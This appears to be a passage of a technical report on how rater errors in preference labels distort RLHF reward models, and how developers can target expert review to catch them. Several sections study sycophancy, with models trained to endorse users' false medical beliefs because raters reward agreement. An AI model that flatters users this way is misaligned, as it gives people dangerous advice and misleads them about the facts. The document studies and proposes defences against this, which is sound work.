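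If the true preference P for the paracetamol answer is 0.8 and the flip rate ε is 0.2, the observed preference is 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' rewards is log(P/(1 − P)). Replacing P with the observed preference shrinks the gap from 1.39 to 0.75. The paracetamol answer still gets the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

The trained model still moves in the right direction, but not as far. In the earlier example, the starting model wrote the paracetamol answer 30% of the time. With β at 1, the full gap would raise that share to 63%, and the smaller gap would raise it to 48%.

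More labels don't restore the lost gap, because the estimate still settles on 0.75 instead of 1.39. They do show more reliably which answer is ahead, although with these numbers it takes nearly four times as many labels to be as sure as without flips. A higher β can't fully make up for the lost gap either, because flips shrink strong preferences by a larger proportion than weak ones.

| Raters who really prefer the safer answer | Reward gap with no flips | Reward gap with 20% flips |
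|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

When raters mistakenly reverse one label in five, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so the reward model's scores for two answers can't differ by more than 1.39. An answer that 99% of raters would reject should trail the alternative by more than three times as much as one that 80% would reject, but with these errors it trails by less than twice as much.

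### When the wrong answer reads better

Systematic error can make more than half of the labels wrong. Suppose experts pick the correct answer 90% of the time, but lay raters pick it only 10% of the time because the wrong answer reads better. If lay raters supply a share q of the labels and experts supply the rest, the share of labels that favor the correct answer is 0.9 − 0.8q.

| Share of lay raters | Correct answer wins | Correct answer's reward lead |
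|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

Once more than half the raters are laypeople, the wrong answer earns the higher reward and training makes it more common. Collecting more labels only reinforces the mistake, as with the majority votes described earlier.

The arithmetic is the same as for random flips, with P at 0.9 and ε equal to q. But carelessness alone can't push ε above one half, because a rater who picks at random is still right half the time. Raters do worse than chance only when something draws them towards the wrong answer, such as a reassuring tone or a misconception they share with the user.

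Raters sometimes do worse than chance, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task did after the model had trained on human approval. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's preferences in two robot-control datasets contradicted the task's true reward 60% and 55% of the time. Those people were not necessarily careless, since they may have been judging something the programmed reward did not measure, but their labels would still teach a robot the wrong task.

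### Errors that concentrate on a few prompts

Error rates also vary from prompt to prompt. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of raters who value emotional validation and so prefer the wrong answer on prompts where it offers more comfort. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the error rate as ρ(x), which depends on the prompt and answer x. They show that ordinary training minimises, on average,

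$$(1-\rho(x))\,L_{\text{true}}(x) + \rho(x)\,L_{\text{wrong}}(x)$$

where L_true measures how far the model's prediction is from the true label and L_wrong how far it is from the wrong one. Where ρ(x) is high, the second term dominates and the model fits the mistake.

A low average error rate can hide a high error rate on rare, dangerous prompts. Suppose a dataset has 9,900 ordinary questions, on which raters are wrong 4% of the time, and 100 questions about dangerous drug combinations, on which they are wrong 70% of the time. The average error rate is only 4.7%, but the reward model learns to prefer the dangerous answer on all 100 drug questions.

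The usual check would not reveal this, because developers test a reward model on held-back labels from the same raters who labeled the training data. A model that had learned the majority view on every question would match 95.7% of those labels, while one that ranked every pair correctly would match only 95.3%. The developer would therefore choose the model that had learned the majority view, even though it is the dangerous one.

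Correcting for the average error rate makes the estimate of raters' true preferences slightly worse. On the drug questions, the safer answer wins 30% of its comparisons. If the developer assumes that slips reversed 4.7% of all labels and solves the flip formula for P, the estimated share of raters who prefer the safer answer falls to 28%.

The developer needs to know how often raters are wrong on each prompt, but can't work this out from comparisons alone. If an answer wins 30% of the time, it may be correct and the raters wrong 70% of the time, or it may be incorrect and the raters wrong 30% of the time. The labels look the same in both cases, so the developer needs outside information to tell them apart, such as the small set of expert-checked labels that *CleanRM* uses.

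In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each pair's flip rate from features of the two answers, including their length and how predictable the text is to the model. They tested this by reversing the labels of pairs with particular features, then training a one-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). An AI judge compared the trained model's answers with those the model gave before this training.

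On a dataset where the better answer was usually obvious, a DPO model trained on the original labels won 87% of comparisons against the model it started from. With 10% of the labels reversed, it won 34%, so training had made it worse. Its accuracy at ranking pairs fell much less, from 98.9% to 93.5%. Xu and colleagues' own method won 89% despite the reversed labels.

The effect was much smaller on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, where DPO's win rate fell from 67% to 60%. The test also favoured the new method, because the researchers made the errors depend on the kind of features that method uses. Length may help identify tired raters, but it is unlikely to show that an answer has missed a drug interaction.

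Errors on close calls also seem to do more damage than errors on clear ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest reward gaps between answers changed the smaller model's preferred answer on 23% of pairs. Reversing those with the smallest gaps changed it on 40%, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random (44%).

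This is a problem if raters make most of their mistakes on close calls, as seems likely. But raters can also make medical mistakes on pairs that don't look close. If almost every lay rater prefers the calm ibuprofen answer, the reward model will learn to score it much higher than the other answer and treat the pair as easy.

### How much noise training tolerates

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much label error training can tolerate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons that raters had marked on a seven-level scale, from much worse to much better. They replaced some labels with random levels and measured how often the model ranked pairs correctly on two standard tests.

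| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% corruption matched the clean baseline. It did on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench the model made about a quarter more errors. That loss is still small for a dataset in which a quarter of the labels are random.

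The 25% figure also overstates how many labels favored the wrong answer. A label drawn at random from seven levels falls on the opposite side of the scale three times in seven, so the procedure reversed about 11% of preferences. According to the flip formula, a rate that low shrinks the reward gaps, but the better answer still gets the higher reward.

The researchers also tested what they call systematic noise, which moved each label one level up or down with equal probability. It did almost no harm, even when it affected every label. This noise had no consistent direction, and it could turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse a preference. The result therefore doesn't show how a mistake shared by many raters would affect training.

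Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no safe level of noise in training where a program rewards the model if its answer matches an answer key. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned mathematics nearly as well from wrong keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data from one such study and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct or could not be relied on to be wrong.

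After removing those, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on wrong keys alone. It scored 8 to 10% lower on mathematics tests than a model trained on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Smaller amounts of noise did less damage, but scores still fell 1.5% when 10% of the keys were wrong. Five algorithms with features meant to make training more robust did not solve the problem.

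Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for turning plain-English questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1% lower than models trained on the corrected ones.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one tested how well a reward model ranked answers and the other tested the final model's own answers. A loss of 1.5% at 10% noise is also small.

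The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or repeated. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels at random, correct labels on similar questions could outweigh the bad ones. A wrong answer key is wrong every time the model attempts that question, so the flip rate for that question is 100%. Zhu and Kang object to a study that reversed rewards at random, because real answer-checking programs make the same mistake each time.

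The wrong keys in the mathematics experiment were also mistakes that the model tended to make. It could match them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than when it trained on correct keys. Training therefore strengthened the model's existing errors. A lay rater who approves a plausible but false medical answer similarly reinforces an error that the model was already likely to produce.

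Neither experiment involved medical or legal advice, and Zhu and Kang leave open whether their result extends to open-ended questions. But when raters lack knowledge, they repeat their mistakes across similar questions, much as a wrong answer key repeats the same error each time the model attempts a question. Training probably tolerates these repeated mistakes less well than it tolerates random labels.

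Random errors can also damage a reward model while barely changing its ranking accuracy. When Wu reversed 10% of the HH-RLHF labels at random, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But its average reward gap halved once 16% of the labels were reversed, and the larger model's gap halved at 33%. The flip formula gives a similar figure of 22% for a pair with a true preference of 0.8. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so it barely changes as the gap shrinks.

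Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the model trained on the original labels. Choosing this way helped less as the error rate rose, and did not help at all when half the labels were reversed. But the scores from every model trained on corrupted labels rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

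The reward model trained with half of the labels reversed still scored longer answers higher. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels. So even when labels carry no information about quality, a reward model may train the policy to write longer answers.

### The estimated error rate in HH-RLHF

These experiments added errors to datasets that already contained some. Pan and colleagues estimated how many by running Cleanlab, a program for finding mislabelled data, on five public datasets.

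| Dataset | Labels flagged |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 38.97% |
| SHP | 47.77% |

The HH-RLHF figure comes from Cleanlab, which flagged 125,334 of 321,600 labels. Pan and colleagues describe these labels only as "potentially" noisy. Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier trained on the rest of the data confidently rejects it, and either the rater or the classifier may be wrong.

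The format of the data probably inflates the figure. Pan and colleagues' method scores each answer by itself, but HH-RLHF records which of two answers a rater preferred. When both answers are poor, a classifier given only the preferred answer may reasonably predict that it was rejected, and the program then flags a correct label. The two datasets with the highest rates, HH-RLHF and SHP, consist of comparisons, while the other three include separate ratings of each answer.

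Cleanlab can also miss errors. If most raters prefer answers that overlook drug interactions, the classifier learns the same preference and is unlikely to flag their labels. The true error rate in HH-RLHF could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate, and PKU-SafeRLHF's 1.44% does not show that its labels are sound.

Agreement between labellers gives another rough estimate of the error rate. Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the raters who labelled HH-RLHF. If the researchers were always right, the raters were wrong 37% of the time. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, that rate was about 25%. Both estimates assume that every pair of responses has a right answer, which is doubtful for a dataset of general conversation.

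Asking raters to check their own labels might not help much. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. The participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet.

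### How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues traced one systematic error, a preference for answers that agree with the user, from the raters to the trained model. Their theory covers prompts where the user holds a false belief, such as the message from the man with angina who thought he could stop his bisoprolol at once. They let A equal 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. They define a model's sycophancy as the average of A, which is how often the model endorses the false belief.

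The first step takes the reward as given. In the idealised solution, training multiplies each answer's probability by an amount proportional to e^(βr). The resulting change in sycophancy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

The covariance is positive if the starting model's answers that agree with the user have higher values of e^(βr), on average, than those that correct the user. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones.

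Training therefore has little to amplify if the starting model almost never endorses the belief. The same reasoning applies when a developer skips this training and instead picks the highest-scoring of several answers.

The second step simplifies the condition for weak training, where β is small. In that case e^(βr) is approximately 1 + βr, so the condition depends only on average rewards. Sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average reward the mean reward gap.

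The third step relates the reward gap to the raters' choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the gap. For each such pair, the researchers take the log-odds that a rater chooses the agreeing answer, then average over all the pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the mean reward gap. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, agreeing answers get 0.41 points more reward on average, and even light training increases sycophancy.

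Raters with this bias may reward a model for taking opposite sides of a debate with different users, such as telling one that statins are poison and another that everyone should take them.

Answers that agree with the user can win most comparisons against cautious answers and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers to the man with angina are mildly flattering and beat the cautious answer 60% of the time. The other 10% urge him to throw his tablets away and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 points lower than the cautious answer's, because the few that almost always lose have a much lower reward.

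Training slightly reduces agreement when β is below about 0.1, but stronger training increases it. A model that starts by agreeing half the time agrees 57% of the time with β at 1 and 75% with β at 3. Training soon eliminates the outrageous answers, then favours the flattering ones over the cautious one. A developer who tested only a lightly trained model would have concluded that the raters' bias was harmless.

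Random errors can make this worse. They preserve the direction of each preference but can still reverse an average over many pairs, because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. If slips reverse 20% of the labels in the same example, the flattering answers' lead shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24 and the outrageous answers' deficit shrinks from 4.60 to 1.35. The average gap then changes from 0.09 points against agreement to about 0.08 in favour of it.

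### What the theory assumes

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact solution. Their link between raters' bias and reward also requires the raters' choices to fit the Bradley-Terry model. If the choices don't fit, the link is guaranteed only when the raters' bias is large compared with the model's error in predicting their choices. In one of their examples, four answers have an average bias of 0.32 towards agreement, but the fitted model scores agreement 0.07 points lower.

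Real systems also combine several rewards, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update, so the theory can show the direction in which one reward changes a model's behavior, but not how the whole product will behave.

It also doesn't explain why raters prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or that the rater may hold the same false belief as the user. If shared beliefs are a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They did not test this conjecture. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings are especially risky, because the rater is always the person who asked.

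### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's doubt or mistaken guess to factual questions. In one example, the user asked how to protect against defamation claims in the US, then challenged the model's correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

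The reward models gave factual answers the higher average score on most prompts, but gave answers that agreed with the user the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40%. This rate was similar across three reward models, the largest of which had about seven billion parameters. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer the model had already given than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

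The researchers then sampled answers from a different model and used a reward model to pick the best. As the reward model had more answers to choose from, sycophancy rose on prompts where it had favoured agreement and fell on the others. This fits the theory, but the result is partly built in, because the same reward model's scores were used to sort the prompts and pick the answers. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

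The 30 to 40% figure may not measure agreement alone. The researchers gave the model different instructions to produce the two sets of answers and did not control for length or emotional tone, so the agreeing answers may also have sounded warmer or more confident. The questions were mostly general knowledge, so the rate for medical or legal advice could be higher or lower.

### A penalty for agreement

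Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example without random slips, the penalty is 0.30 points when β is 1. Of all the policies that keep agreement at or below its starting level, this penalty provably produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The model should therefore keep most of what it learned from the raters about other qualities.

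The researchers did not test the penalty, although they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a score for agreement reduced sycophancy. The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so if the starting model endorsed the false belief half the time, the corrected model still would.

Developers would need to detect agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief by what it leaves out. They would also need to know which beliefs are false. The man with angina sent almost the same message as the woman whose doctor had said she no longer needed her medicine, and penalizing agreement with both would train the model to contradict her.

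## Choosing which judgements experts should review

No developer can pay doctors or lawyers to check every label, so somebody has to decide which labels they see. A review is worth doing when

$$p \times h \times c > k$$

where p is the chance that the label is wrong, h is the harm if the error stands, c is the chance that the expert corrects it, and k is the cost of the review. With a fixed number of reviews, the developer ranks the labels by p × h × c and works down the list until the money runs out.

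A low value for p, h or c can make a review pointless. A rater who preferred the clumsier of two polite closing sentences probably made a mistake, but the mistake will hurt nobody. Wrong labels on answers to suicidal users could do great harm, but psychiatrists disagree so much about such answers that one more opinion may not settle which label is right. A judgement of an answer that cites an invented legal precedent is a better one to review, because the invention can lose someone a case and a lawyer can quickly detect it.

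### A budget of 1,000 reviews

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference labels, of which 2,000 are wrong, and can pay experts to review 1,000 of them. Assume for now that the experts correct every error they see. If the developer picks labels at random, about one in five will be wrong, so the experts will fix about 200 errors and leave about 1,800. If the developer uses a flagging method and 60% of the labels it picks are wrong, the experts will fix 600 errors and leave 1,400.

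Flagging triples the number of errors experts find per review, but the dataset's error rate falls only from 20% to 14%. Even if every label sent to an expert were wrong, 1,000 errors would remain.

The errors that remain are also harder to find. Flagging methods look for signs of uncertainty, such as near-equal scores from a reward model or disagreement between several models. When most raters make the same mistake, as with the calm ibuprofen answer, the reward model's scores match their labels and the pair appears to be among the most reliable in the dataset, so adding a second model helps only if it doesn't share the mistake.

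Paying experts to review more flagged judgements doesn't solve this. If half of the 2,000 errors are confident mistakes of this kind, a method that flags only doubtful labels can find at most the other 1,000. Eventually most of the labels it flags will be correct, and the developer may conclude that the data is clean.

A random audit guards against that conclusion. The developer could spend 700 reviews on flagged labels and 300 on labels drawn at random from the other 9,300. At the same 60% success rate, the flagged reviews would fix 420 errors. The remaining 1,580 errors make up 17% of the unflagged labels, so the experts should find about 51 among the 300 they audit. From that 17% error rate in the audit, the developer can estimate that the 9,300 unflagged labels contain about 1,580 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1,200 to 2,000.

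The audit reduces the number of corrections from 600 to about 471, but it shows the developer that most of the errors remain and provides examples. If several of the 51 examples involve drug interactions, the developer knows to look for more errors of that kind.

Audits are less informative about rare errors. If the 300 labels contain no dosing errors, the rate among all the unflagged labels could still be as high as 1%, or about 90 labels. A developer worried about doses should therefore draw a separate random sample of labels about doses. The audit also can't reveal a mistake that the experts share.

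### When some errors matter more

So far every error has counted the same. Now suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 labels concern drug doses and 100 of those are wrong. The raters and the reward model are confident about all of them, so the flagging method selects none and mostly selects labels about style instead. If a dosing error does 100 times as much harm as any other error, the best plan changes.

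| Labels the experts review | Errors fixed | Dosing errors fixed | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 200 | 10 | 1,190 |
| 1,000 flagged as doubtful | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| All 1,000 about doses | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Reviewing the dosing labels fixes the fewest errors but removes 84% of the total harm. Random review also removes more harm than reviewing flagged labels, because it catches a few dosing errors by chance. A flagged label is six times as likely to be wrong as a dosing label, so the dosing labels should come first as long as a dosing error is more than six times as harmful as other errors, whatever its exact weight.

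The developer can pick out dosing labels for review without knowing which ones are wrong. A search for drug names and units would find most of the labels about doses. In law, the developer might search for filing deadlines, because missing one is more likely to end a claim than a stiff tone in a letter.

The table counts each correction as useful by itself, but a reward model learns to give the higher reward to the answer that most labels favour. If 70 of 100 labels on one pair of answers favour ibuprofen, correcting 15 of them still leaves ibuprofen with 55 labels and the higher reward. A better plan is to ask an expert about the pair once and replace all 100 labels with the expert's verdict.

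### What experts cost

AI companies hire many of their experts through brokers. *Humans in the machine* (bianet, 2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which supply coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026).

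Doctors do this work too. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and software engineers up to $120. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform that began with ordinary survey takers and crowdworkers.

Expert pay varies widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared advertisements open to US residents on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance, the median hourly rate ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listing for people with a degree and two or three years' experience, offers $50 to $60. An "expert" on one platform may therefore earn less than a generalist on another, and readers learn little about the reviewers from a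 claim that experts reviewed a dataset. These are advertised rates for three professions combined, so they don't show what doctors are paid per hour.

If a doctor earns $300 an hour and takes three minutes per label, each review costs $15 before the broker's fee. The 1,000 reviews in the example would cost $15,000, and checking all 10,000 labels would cost $150,000.

The developer can use these prices to apply the rule to single labels. Suppose the developer values the harm from a style error at $5 and from a dosing error at $500, and experts correct 90% of the errors they see. If a flagged style label has a 60% chance of being wrong, reviewing it prevents an expected 0.6 × $5 × 0.9 = $2.70 of harm, which doesn't justify spending $15. A dosing label with a 10% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing, because the review prevents an expected 0.1 × $500 × 0.9 = $45 of harm.

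### RLTHF: labels that a reward model doubts

Researchers have developed several methods for finding likely errors or getting more benefit from each review. None of the published tests of the four methods described here involved doctors or lawyers reviewing labels.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with labels from an AI model, then uses a reward model to pick out the doubtful ones for people to review.

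1. GPT-4o reads written instructions and labels every pair of answers.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's.
3. They rank the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the reward model agrees with the label. Labels with small or moderately negative gaps are doubtful, and people check a batch of them. If the gap is strongly negative, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
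4. They train a new reward model on the confident labels and on the people's labels, which they repeat four times to give them more weight. They leave out many of the doubtful labels that nobody has checked.
5. They repeat the process for several rounds, then use the last reward model to label the whole dataset.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. After people labelled 6% of the dataset, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy. The paper reports that each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as one chosen at random, which implies that random review gained only about one percentage point. On a second dataset of Reddit post summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people labelled 7% of it.

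The method's success depended only partly on choosing the right labels. In a version that began with the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful labels, accuracy ended at 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels (75.7%). A few expert corrections can have little effect among thousands of uncorrected labels unless the developer gives the corrections extra weight.

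In this experiment, though, the "human" labels came from the existing datasets, and nobody reviewed them anew. The researchers had also altered the labels first. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed every label it disagreed with (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit data), and treated the result as the truth. They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and a model trained on the altered labels did perform better. But if the original raters had made a mistake often enough for a reward model to learn it, the test counted that mistake as correct. We therefore can't tell from these results whether RLTHF would catch an error like the ibuprofen one.

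RLTHF checks confident labels before the first round by having people review a sample of them, less than 0.1% of the data. Low agreement between the people and the AI is a sign that the AI has misunderstood the task. For HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs, the sample is at most about 160 labels. If 1% of the confident labels contained a dangerous mistake, a sample of 160 would include none of those mistakes about one time in five, and finding one or two would barely lower agreement.

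The automatic reversals in the third step are riskier if a developer applies the method to lay raters' labels. If most raters prefer the ibuprofen answer, the label from the one pharmacist who chose paracetamol would have a strongly negative gap, and the method would reverse the only correct label. If the method sent that label to a doctor instead, the doctor would confirm it and might realise that the others were wrong.

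### Cases on which several models disagree

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used real experts in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, though the subject was teaching. Two experienced mathematics educators with doctorates sorted what tutors say to pupils into 29 types of teaching move, plus a category for none of them. They had an early version of the written guidelines, which the researchers wanted to improve using as little of the experts' time as possible.

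Six models from six companies first used the guidelines to label 6,595 tutor remarks. The researchers chose different companies because models from the same company tend to give similar answers. They then scored the disagreement on each remark as

$$D = \frac{-\sum_{j} s_j \log_2 s_j}{\log_2 n}$$

where n is the number of models and s_j is the share that chose label j. The score is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all give different labels. An even split of six models between two labels scores 0.39.

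The researchers picked 120 contested remarks that covered many confusions between labels. Each expert labelled 60 of them and explained every choice, without seeing the models' answers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the labels and explanations to rewrite the guidelines. The six models then applied each version of the guidelines to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled.

| Guidelines | Accuracy of the models' labels |
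|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model alone | 53.1% |
| Rewritten by a model, then edited by experts | 53.7% |
| Rewritten using experts' answers to questions | 60.5% |
| Rewritten using experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

Labelling and explaining the remarks took each expert about 2.8 hours, or just under three minutes per remark. By their own estimates, each had spent about 300 hours on the wider project. The 2.8 hours understates the effort involved, because the experts did the short exercise after the six months of work and drew on what they had learned.

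The study also doesn't show how much targeting itself helped, because it had no condition in which the experts explained randomly chosen remarks. Their explanations may have helped more than the choice of remarks did. Disagreement does seem to identify difficult remarks. In a separate check with three models on 825 remarks, the majority's accuracy fell as disagreement rose.

The models could agree and still be wrong. With the early guidelines, they scored only 0.66 out of 1 on the ten labels they disagreed about least (the score, F1, combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct). Many errors were therefore in the labels that reviewers would be least likely to check if they looked for disagreement.

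Correcting one label may change only that label, but an expert who also explains the correction can improve thousands of later ones. In a medical project, for example, a doctor might correct the ibuprofen label and add that any answer recommending a painkiller has to take blood thinners into account.

### CleanRM: a few clean labels to correct the rest

*CleanRM* uses a small set of correct labels to estimate how often the other labels are wrong. It works on judgements of single answers, such as thumbs-up ratings. Error rates can differ between answers, so for each answer it estimates μ, the chance that a rater gives it a thumbs-down if it is good, and ν, the chance that a rater gives it a thumbs-up if it is bad.

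In the first stage, the method guesses these rates and uses them to undo the expected errors in the noisy ratings. It compares the result with the clean labels on similar answers and adjusts its guesses until the two sets match as closely as possible. In the second stage, it trains the reward model with a corrected loss. If the estimated rates are right, this loss equals, on average, the loss from error-free labels.

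The correction is easiest to see for a group of similar answers:

$$\text{share that are good} = \frac{\text{share with a thumbs-up} - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

Suppose 60% of reassuring answers about medicines get a thumbs-up, and users approve half of the bad answers (ν = 0.5) and reject a tenth of the good ones (μ = 0.1). Then only 25% of the answers are good.

The researchers tested the method on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and added artificial errors to the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than if it had predicted the average every time.

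| Dataset | Ordinary training | Correction with one average error rate | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each answer worked much better than assuming one rate for all of them. It also improved the model trained with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models. Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 0.794 on a test of resistance to harmful requests when its reward model was trained with CleanRM, compared with 0.665 with ordinary reward-model training.

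No experts took part, and the artificial errors probably favoured the method. The researchers used another reward model's predictions to choose which labels to reverse, so the errors followed patterns that a language model can detect. The clean labels were also correct by definition, whereas two physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study agreed on only about 70% of pairs.

Another limit that matters in medicine is that CleanRM's guarantee requires μ and ν to add up to less than 1, so raters must approve good answers more often than bad ones. The method can handle users who approve almost everything, as long as they approve good answers slightly more often. If users approve 80% of dangerous answers of some kind and only 60% of safe ones, the two error rates are 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2, and the guarantee fails.

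A developer who can get 1,000 expert reviews could use 500 on a random 5% of the labels, then use CleanRM to estimate the errors in the rest. The same 500 reviews would serve as an audit. Doubtful-looking labels would not suit either purpose because they would make the whole dataset look worse than it is. In the dosing example, however, a random 500 would include only about five wrong dosing labels, which is very few for learning how those errors arise.

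### REALM: how far to trust each rater

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each rater's reliability without any expert labels. The only extra information their method needs is who gave each label. It assumes that a rater with reliability w follows the right answer a share w of the time and otherwise picks at random from the K options:

$$P(\text{rater picks } y) = w\,P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-w}{K}$$

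Training adjusts the model and all the reliability scores together. Suppose the model gives one of three options a 2% chance of being right, and a rater picks it. A rater with a reliability of 0.9 would pick it about 5% of the time, while one with a reliability of 0.1 would pick it about 30% of the time. The label is a strong sign that the model is wrong if it comes from the first rater, but it is probably noise if it comes from the second, so the model barely changes in that case.

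The strongest evidence comes from real crowdworkers who judged whether comments by Wikipedia editors were personal attacks. With one label per comment, ordinary training reached 84.7% accuracy and REALM reached 92.4%. However, the researchers kept only the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers, which made the differences between raters unusually large. On a dataset from trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference. It may therefore help a developer who mixes careful and careless raters, but do little for one whose raters are of similar quality.

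Ghiasvand and colleagues also used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, with three simulated raters. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two were each right 10% of the time. A mid-sized model reached 40.6% accuracy with ordinary training, 51.8% with REALM, and 61.0% when trained on the correct answers.

In a harder version, the two bad raters tended to choose the same wrong answer. REALM still led by 50.7% to 36.4%, so it can sometimes overcome an error that most raters share. But the wrong answer was just the next one on the list. In practice, a shared medical mistake is likely to be plausible, and the model may tend to make it too. A lone pharmacist among lay raters could then look like the unreliable rater.

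REALM is also poorly suited to preference labels because they have only two options, which makes random guessing hard to tell apart from an uncertain model. On one two-option dataset, REALM gave a rater who was right 90% of the time a reliability of 0.28. A developer could still use the scores to rank raters, send experts the labels from the lowest-ranked raters, and audit a random sample of the rest.

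### How expert review goes wrong

All these methods assume that an expert who sees an error will usually correct it. Developers can test this by adding labels they know are wrong and counting how many the experts correct. Review also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, as when OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

Experts who see the existing label may anchor on it, adjusting their judgement too little from that starting point. Suppose doctors who judge the 1,000 flagged pairs without seeing the labels would correct 90% of the 600 errors, or 540. If seeing the labels first halved that rate, they would correct only 270. In Wu's experiment, some people defended answers they had actually rejected, which shows how easily someone can accept a choice they didn't make as their own.

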